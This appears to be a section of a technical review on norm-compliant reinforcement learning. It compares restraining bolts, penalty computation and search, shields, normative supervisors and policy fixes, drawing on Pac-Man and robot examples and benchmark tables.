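One solution is to give each norm its own formula and numerical value, so that an agent scores lower for breaking two norms than for breaking one. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) provides a method for doing this. A restraining bolt, named after a Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient, is a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. An automaton tracks each formula, and the agent receives the reward when its run so far satisfies the formula. The agent sees the automaton states alongside its own state and learns with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't need the transition function.

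The bolt can use sensors that the agent lacks. In one example, a robot at a party must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The robot cannot recognise guests or remember what they have had. The bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and items received, and gives the robot only the states of its automata. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to serve both correctly after about a minute.

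De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from this limited information. But one step of the proof assumes that the facts hidden from the agent do not help predict what happens next. This is reasonable in their party example, where the guests sit in fixed places. If the guests could swap seats without the robot noticing, it could not tell who was a minor.

A restraining bolt does not guarantee that the agent will comply during training or afterwards, because it may require something the agent cannot do. Verifying that an optimal policy complies would take a model of how the agent's actions affect the facts in the formulas.

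### Why rewarding compliance backfires

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that their agents got stuck in cycles when the restraining bolt was given compliance specifications. The bolt rewards the agent when a formula is satisfied, and G (q → p) is true at every step at which q has never held. The agent therefore earns the reward even when the norm isn't in force, and it earns more in a longer run.

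They work through a small map on which the merchant must not fell trees. It earns 50 points for each resource it gathers and 100 for each one it sells. Let r be the reward for compliance and γ the discount factor. Starting in the dangerous area, the merchant has three plans to consider: gather ore only, gather both ore and wood, or keep trying to escape until the game ends after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50. Obeying is better than felling the tree if

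r > 50 + 100γ⁶

and finishing the task is better than staying in the dangerous area if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.1 and below 60.0, so no reward works. At γ = 0.8, any reward between about 76 and 123 works. But as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the discount factor may already be tuned for the agent's main task.

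Penalties remove the upper limit on r. If the merchant instead loses r points for felling the tree, the first condition stays the same, so r must still exceed 103.1. But the merchant now earns no points for lingering in the dangerous area, so any penalty above 103.1 works.

### Normative restraining bolts

A normative restraining bolt therefore pairs each norm with a formula that describes its violation, and with a penalty rᵢ. At each step the agent's reward is

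R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ

where R is the ordinary reward, q₁ to q_N are the automaton states, and the sum covers every norm whose automaton detects a violation at that step. The automata read the agent's action as well as the labels. A formula can therefore mention "hand over goods" directly, and nobody has to describe the effects of the action.

The 2024 paper has a template for each type of obligation, in which q triggers the norm and d is a deadline:

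| Type of norm | What it requires or allows | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation | Whenever q holds, p must hold too | F (q ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance obligation | After q, p must hold at every step until d | F (q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| Achievement obligation | After q, p must hold at least once before d | F (q ∧ (¬p U d)) |
| Permission | If e holds as well as q, p may be false | F (q ∧ e ∧ ¬p) |

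The formula for a permission carries a positive reward that cancels the penalty for breaking the obligation. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for felling a tree but got 100 points back if it was carrying no wood, so it felled exactly one tree.

All these formulas begin with "eventually", so once a run satisfies one, it satisfies it permanently. The program therefore resets the automaton after each violation, so that the agent isn't penalized after the violation has ended. The automaton returns to its initial state if the obligation was punctual or an achievement obligation. For a maintenance obligation, which is still in force, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation.

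The rule about wet wheels shows the difference. It can be a maintenance obligation to stay off the carpet until the robot reaches the mat, or an achievement obligation to reach the mat before the carpet. Both templates give the same formula:

F (spill ∧ (¬mat U carpet))

Suppose the robot crosses a spill and then drives over three squares of carpet. It receives three penalties under the maintenance obligation, because the automaton goes back to "wet" after each square, but only one under the achievement obligation, because the automaton goes back to "clear". A designer who cares about the amount of dirt would probably want the maintenance obligation.

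For the pacifist merchant, the bolt deducted 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. The merchant therefore loses nothing by staying safe, 5 points by negotiating in danger, and 125 by fighting there, which gives the three-way ranking that a single formula could not express. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant handed over its goods in the unavoidable area and went around the other one. The reset matters here too, because without it the merchant would have received the same penalty whether or not it entered the second area.

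Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. They also had to set up the game so that the merchant kept moving towards the market, because otherwise it could have avoided every penalty by staying near home.

### Computing the penalties

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to calculate penalties instead of setting them by trial and error. The designer only ranks the norms by importance. The program treats each norm as a separate objective and searches for the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking.

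The delivery robot's long route is better than its short one once the penalty exceeds 30, the break-even point from earlier. A third policy drives to the edge, turns back and then takes the long route. No penalty can make this policy best, because it earns less than the long route alone and carries more risk. The policies that are best for some choice of penalties make up the convex hull, which here consists of the long and short routes. The program computes the hull and selects the policy that fits the designer's ranking. It then uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties that make the selected policy best.

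In the merchant game, reaching the market before sunset was now the most important norm, followed by avoiding danger. With only the ban on danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. The less important norm has the larger penalty, presumably because the merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it sells goods, whereas the dangerous path offers more resources. For the pacifist norms, the program computed that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, compared with the 5 and 120 chosen by hand.

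Neufeld and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under the computed penalties minimizes violations of the most important norm first, then those of the next, and so on. The proof uses a discounted count of violations, so later ones count less, and it covers the optimal policy but not the training that leads to it.

With separate objectives, a norm can also be suspended without retraining the agent. In one test, permission to fell one tree took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, felled the second and left the rest alone.

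Calculating the penalties can take a lot of time and memory. The hull can contain as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Finding the two penalties for the sunset example took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory, although the program handled the pacifist norms on a machine with 16 GB. The algorithm also needs the transition function, because it performs a form of value iteration. The agent can still learn by Q-learning, but the designer needs much the same information to calculate its penalties as for a probabilistic shield.

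### Searching for the penalties

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues avoid this with a program that trains agents on different combinations of penalties and keeps the combination that performs best. The program needs only the results of test games, so the transition function can remain unknown.

The best combination is the one with the highest score, which is a weighted sum of the share of the maximum reward earned and, for each norm, the share of possible violations avoided. A factor b sets the weight of the norms. With b = 10 and two ranked norms, the more important norm counts 100 times as much as the reward, and the less important one 10 times as much. A very large b would enforce a strict order of priority. In tests with two ranked norms, raising b led to slightly fewer violations of the more important norm but many more of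 the other, so the researchers prefer a moderate value.

For each set of norms, the program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, and trained five agents with each combination. Training an agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 core-hours. As a check, the researchers also ran the search on the merchant game, where it found different penalties from the convex hull calculation but led to the same behaviour.

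### Pac-Man with conflicting norms

The main tests used a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Eating a ghost again earns 200 points. The researchers combined several norms:

- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, so it conflicts with "vegan".
- "Penalty" requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost, which makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation.

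They compared two learning algorithms, PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table. Each result is an average over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each:

| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games violating "hungry" | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
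| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

Under the vegan norm, the DQN agents ate about one ghost in 110 games, down from almost four per game. Their score fell by about 620 points, less than the roughly 740 they had earned from eating ghosts, and they won more games. The agents therefore lost the points for eating ghosts but did not get worse at the rest of the game. The search had settled on a penalty of 1,637 points per ghost, about eight times what the agents earn for eating one.

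When "hungry" conflicts with "vegan" and takes priority, the agent should ideally eat exactly one ghost per game. PPO came close, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. DQN won fewer than one game in five. This may be partly because the search had chosen these penalties using PPO, but DQN had also done much worse in earlier trials with penalties set by hand. Oddly, DQN recovered when the researchers added the third norm, so a conflict between norms does not always make it fail. PPO broke the contrary-to-duty obligation about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never did.

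Permissions worked better with DQN than with PPO. When the norms allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts and 0.05 orange ones per game. The PPO agents ate only 0.73 blue ghosts, probably because they had trouble distinguishing the two colors.

These agents received a list of 83 facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts. DQN agents that saw only the screen and the automaton states also learned the vegan norm, with about one violation in 1,000 games, but they did not learn to handle the conflicting norms. The penalty for breaking "hungry" arrives only when the score reaches 100, and the agents struggled to connect it with a ghost they had failed to eat much earlier.

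The researchers also compared their results with published figures for OFTEN-DEEPRL, a method that plans around norms with an abstract model of the game. OFTEN-DEEPRL had 0.06 violations per game under the vegan norm and 0.03 when Pac-Man could eat blue ghosts. Agents with normative restraining bolts had fewer violations under the vegan norm and about the same number, between 0.02 and 0.05, when blue ghosts were allowed. These agents used no model but trained for more steps, while planning makes each step considerably slower in OFTEN-DEEPRL.

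## Choosing between temporal-logic and norm-guided methods

Restraining bolts express norms in temporal logic, yet an agent can learn from them without a transition function. This seems to conflict with Alcaraz's claim that safe reinforcement learning with LTL requires knowing or learning the transitions, which would mean that a designer who writes rules in temporal logic always needs a transition model. Alcaraz presents norm-guided learning as an improvement on the LTL methods, conceding that writing norms takes a good deal of expert knowledge but considering this much better than needing the transitions. Alcaraz adds in a footnote that dependence on a model makes the LTL methods "hardly scalable".

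### The works cited for the claim

Only two of the five works Alcaraz cites start from temporal-logic rules and need the transition graph or transition probabilities. They are the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues and of Jansen and colleagues.

Another two describe the normative supervisor, which uses defeasible deontic logic and learns no transitions, though its designers wrote some knowledge of consequences into it by hand. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues forbid Pac-Man to eat ghosts and add norms under which moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and at most one step from the cell to the north. Pac-Man can't know which way the ghost will move, so every move that could reasonably end in eating it counts as a violation. These norms amount to a one-step transition graph, limited to the facts that matter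 for the rule.

The later paper, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), contrasts the supervisor with LTL shields, noting that a shield is computed before the agent starts, whereas the supervisor checks actions while the agent runs and uses a logic made for norms. The supervisor's lack of foresight, which Alcaraz criticises elsewhere in the thesis, comes from having no model of what happens after the next step.

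The fifth work, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025), does need the transition function. Its rules are in a deontic logic built on PCTL, a probabilistic branching-time logic, rather than in LTL. Alcaraz describes the agent as learning the transition probabilities, but the published algorithm takes them as input.

The claim therefore mixes the language of the rule with what the designer or the agent knows about the transitions. All four combinations exist:

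| | Uses the transition function or graph | Learns without either |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in temporal logic | Shield of Alshiekh and colleagues | Automaton-guided Q-learning of Hasanbeig and colleagues |
| Rule as a norm | Constrained policy improvement of Makarova and Abbas | Norm-guided agent of Neufeld |

Restraining bolts belong in both rows because they use LTLf to describe norm violations. They move to the left-hand column if the designer calculates the penalties from a model.

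Norm-guided agents do not need the transition function because they use Q-learning, not because their rules are norms. An agent could learn the violation value Q_V just as well from an automaton that signals each violation of an LTL rule.

### Does a model scale worse?

Alcaraz argues that real environments have too many states for a program to store where every action leads. But a table of violation values also needs an entry for every state and action. If each action has at most k possible next states (k is 2 for the delivery robot), the transition table is only about k times as large.

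A neural network can replace the table and estimate values for states the agent has never visited. Norm-guided agents can use a neural network in principle, but Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO, the design in which stakeholders debate exceptions, only with Q-learning tables. In the thesis, Alcaraz leaves deep Q-learning to future work and warns that the agent may not learn satisfactorily with it. The taxi's environment had at most 2,400 states because the agent observed only its cell (one of 100), the time (one of 12 slots) and whether it had a passenger.

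Methods that use a model have handled much larger environments. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) report a program that checks obligations in MDPs with tens of thousands of states. Some shields handle billions of states. The scaling argument against them is stronger when nobody can write down the model, as with a robot that sees through a camera.

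### Obligations over a known transition function

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the drone in another direction. The reward favours the shortest route, but the drone also has an obligation to avoid a playground with high probability. One algorithm checks whether the reward-maximising policy already meets such an obligation, and another adjusts the policy until it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state that their approach relies entirely on the system's dynamics.

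Makarova and Abbas build on this work. Their logic is a "stit" logic, short for "sees to it that". An agent ought to see to it that something holds if every optimal action guarantees it. This definition causes trouble when a rule conflicts with the agent's task, because the action that is optimal for the task may then break the rule. Makarova and Abbas therefore assume a second, unwritten reward that makes keeping the rule optimal. The algorithm never uses this reward. It works only with the content of the obligation, which has the form

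P≥λ(Φ U Ψ)

This requires that, with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ does. For example, the robot must stay out of the restricted area until it reaches the goal. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward that meets this requirement:

1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement.
2. For each state s, calculate x(s), the probability of satisfying "Φ until Ψ" from there under the current policy.
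3. For each action a, calculate Y(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′), and keep the actions for which Y is at least λ.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if it improves the reward.
5. Repeat until no state changes its action.

The second and third steps use the transition probabilities. The calculation does not use the deontic part of the logic, so in practice the method is similar to those that constrain an agent with a temporal formula.

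Makarova and Abbas prove that the procedure ends with a policy that meets the requirement and that no permitted change in a single state can improve. The proof has a gap, though, because the third step tests a new action as if the agent took it once and then returned to the old policy. Suppose the delivery robot must reach the goal safely with probability at least 0.94 and receives a reward of 0.5 for each photograph it takes at the edge. Under the safest policy, the robot takes the long route and turns back if it is ever at the edge. "Short" passes the test with a probability of 0.95, since one trip to the edge carries a 0.05 risk of slipping. With a discount factor of 0.99, it also gives a higher return, about 7 compared with 6. But once "short" is part of the policy, the robot takes it every time it returns to the start. It then goes back and forth between the start and the edge until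 it slips, so the probability of reaching the goal safely drops from 1 to 0.

The experiments are too small to settle how well the method works. They used one MDP with four states and another with six, so the researchers could find the best policy by trying every one. In one test on the larger MDP, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best was worth 78.71. Choosing some actions at random helped it avoid getting stuck at such policies, but for a rule that also involved avoiding a hazard, the best setting found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. The method also doesn't handle conflicts between norms, which are one of the main reasons for using a deontic logic.

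### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter (2025) use a model to repair a policy. Their policy fixes change the agent's decisions as little as possible while making them comply with the norms. They find these fixes with answer-set programming, in which the designer describes the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for one. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) applied policy fixes to deep reinforcement learning and also developed OFTEN-DEEPRL, which builds the fixes directly into the agent's policy. According to Neufeld and colleagues, both approaches need an abstract model of the environment and can handle only maintenance obligations.

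Neufeld and colleagues compare their normative restraining bolts with figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published for the other two methods. The "vegetarian" norms are the vegan norm plus the permission to eat blue ghosts:

| Norms | Method | Games won | Score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Bolts with PPO | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
| Vegan | Bolts with DQN | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
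| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Vegan | Policy fixes | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Vegetarian | Bolts with PPO | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
| Vegetarian | Bolts with DQN | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Vegetarian | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Vegetarian | Policy fixes | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

Under the vegan norm, the bolts had the fewest violations and the highest scores, so having a model gave the other methods no visible advantage. The results under the vegetarian norm are less clear. PPO had the fewest violations but scored well below OFTEN-DEEPRL, while DQN scored highest but broke the norm more often.

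The search for the vegan penalty alone took 1.25 billion training steps. That many steps is practical in a game that runs quickly on a computer, but not on a physical robot. The comparison also leaves out the conflicting norms and the contrary-to-duty obligation, which nobody had modelled for the other two methods.

### What each method asks of the designer

A shield and a norm-guided agent differ both in the language of the rule and in their knowledge of transitions. The supervisor is a third option, since it reasons from norms but does no learning of its own:

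| | Shield with a known model | Normative supervisor | Norm-guided agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Transition graph, plus probabilities if some risk is acceptable | Norms, labels, immediate effects of actions | Norms and labels |
| Violations during training | None for hard rules, if the model is right | Prevents only those it can recognise at the next step | Learns from them |
| Guarantee afterwards | Holds while the model is right and the shield is on | Covers single actions, when a compliant one exists | None without a separate test |
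| Foresight | The whole run or a fixed horizon | One step | As far as past violations have taught it |
| Exceptions and conflicts | The designer resolves them in the formula | A theorem prover handles them | As for the supervisor, during training |
| Size of environment | The part relevant to safety must be small enough to compute | One check per step | Large, if a neural network replaces the table |
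| Changing a rule | Recompute the shield | Edit the norms | Retrain |

The choice of method can depend on how often the rules change. Neufeld and colleagues note that an agent that has learned its norms must retrain whenever they change. With a supervisor, a new norm takes effect at the next step. The supervisor also records each violation, which helps the designer find gaps in the norms. In the vegetarian version of Pac-Man, the agent reached full compliance only after Neufeld and colleagues used these records to add missing norms.

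Updating a shield can take from seconds for a small grid to hours for a large maze. The trained policy can stay in place, but it may perform poorly if the new shield blocks the actions it relies on.

Alcaraz objects that an adviser that reasons during operation may permanently tie up onboard computing power, but the load need not be large. In Alcaraz's measurement, a laptop processor took 6 milliseconds to settle a debate with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them.

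### Questions for the designer

A designer can narrow down the options with four questions, starting with the one that rules out the most:

1. Can the agent afford a violation during training? In a simulator it usually can. If it can't, norm-guided learning alone won't do. The agent needs protection from the first step, which requires at least a transition graph or bounds on some of the transition probabilities. If no such knowledge is available, the agent should not train on the real system.

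2. Is there a trustworthy transition graph or simulator? A graph is enough for a shield that enforces hard rules. A simulator allows a norm-guided agent to make its mistakes harmlessly, and its samples can also provide the probability ranges for a robust shield.

3. Do the rules conflict or have exceptions? The designer can write one or two exceptions into a formula by hand. A larger set of norms with priorities, or an obligation that applies after a violation, is easier to handle with a supervisor or a norm-guided agent. If these norms also involve deadlines or depend on past events, restraining bolts are a better choice.

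4. Does the probability of a violation have to stay below a stated limit? With known transition probabilities or reliable ranges for them, the designer can compute a suitable shield, provided that its limit covers the whole run and not just each action. Otherwise, the designer has to freeze the trained policy and test it over enough episodes.

The answers often differ from rule to rule, so one agent may need more than one method.

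### A warehouse robot and a game-playing agent

Suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a person while it is moving, even during training, so it needs a shield. The designer can use an upper limit on people's speed instead of predicting where they will walk.

If the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops within one second, after 0.75 metres. It makes a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so it may travel another 0.3 metres before it starts braking. A person walking towards it at up to 2 metres per second covers up to 2.4 metres in those 1.2 seconds. The shield must make the robot brake whenever a person is within 3.45 metres. If the designer allows for someone running at 5 metres per second, the distance grows to 7.05 metres, and the robot may stand still for much of the day.

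The warehouse also has less serious rules. The robot must not block an aisle unless it is loading, and if it does block one, it must move when another vehicle approaches. These rules include an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation, and breaking them in a simulator harms nobody. The robot can therefore learn them with a norm-guided method.

If a manager closes an aisle for the afternoon, a supervisor can enforce the new rule immediately. But the supervisor will stop the robot only at the entrance to the aisle, so the robot may keep having to turn around there until someone retrains it or updates its route planner. If the operator has promised that the robot will block aisles on no more than 1% of trips, the finished policy still needs to pass the usual test of 299 trips without a violation.

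A Pac-Man agent's violations are harmless, and it can train in the game itself. If it has to follow the conflicting "vegan" and "hungry" norms, restraining bolts with PPO are a good fit, as Neufeld and colleagues found. A shield is also possible because the game's code determines every transition, but building one would take a lot of work to prevent mistakes that do no damage.

### Combining a shield with learned violation values

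The warehouse robot needs a shield for collisions and learned violation values for everything else. The simplest way to combine them is to apply the shield first at each step, removing every action that could lead to a collision. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions lexicographically, minimizing violations before maximizing reward. If the shield enforces a hard rule and its model is right, mistakes in the learned values cannot cause a collision.

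The learning rule must change so that it takes the maximum violation value only over the actions the shield permits. Suppose the robot reaches a crossing where the shield blocks "go" because a person is near. The only permitted action is "wait", which blocks the aisle and has a violation value of −1. The robot never tries "go" there, so the violation value of "go" stays at its initial 0, the best possible score. If the update for the previous state takes the maximum over both actions, it uses 0, and the robot never learns that driving to this crossing leads to a violation.

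The shield can also block an action that a norm requires. For example, the robot may have to clear an aisle when the only way out leads towards a person. The shield should take priority, but the program should still report the norm violation so that the robot learns to avoid such situations. The shield must stay on after training because the learned values contain no information about collisions.

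Neufeld tested a simpler combination in Pac-Man, using the supervisor as the filter. Filtered agents won far more often if they had also learned from the norms. Alcaraz gives a reason to expect such a benefit. When a filter finds no legal action, an agent trained only on rewards cannot predict which illegal action will lead to the fewest violations later.

But Neufeld's filter looked only one step ahead, and it enforced the same norms the agent had learned. The warehouse design would use a shield that looks further ahead and enforces a different rule. Neither Alcaraz's taxi experiments nor the Pac-Man experiments with restraining bolts include such a shield. A direct test would be to train the same agent with the shield alone, with violation values alone and with both, and count collisions and lesser violations separately.
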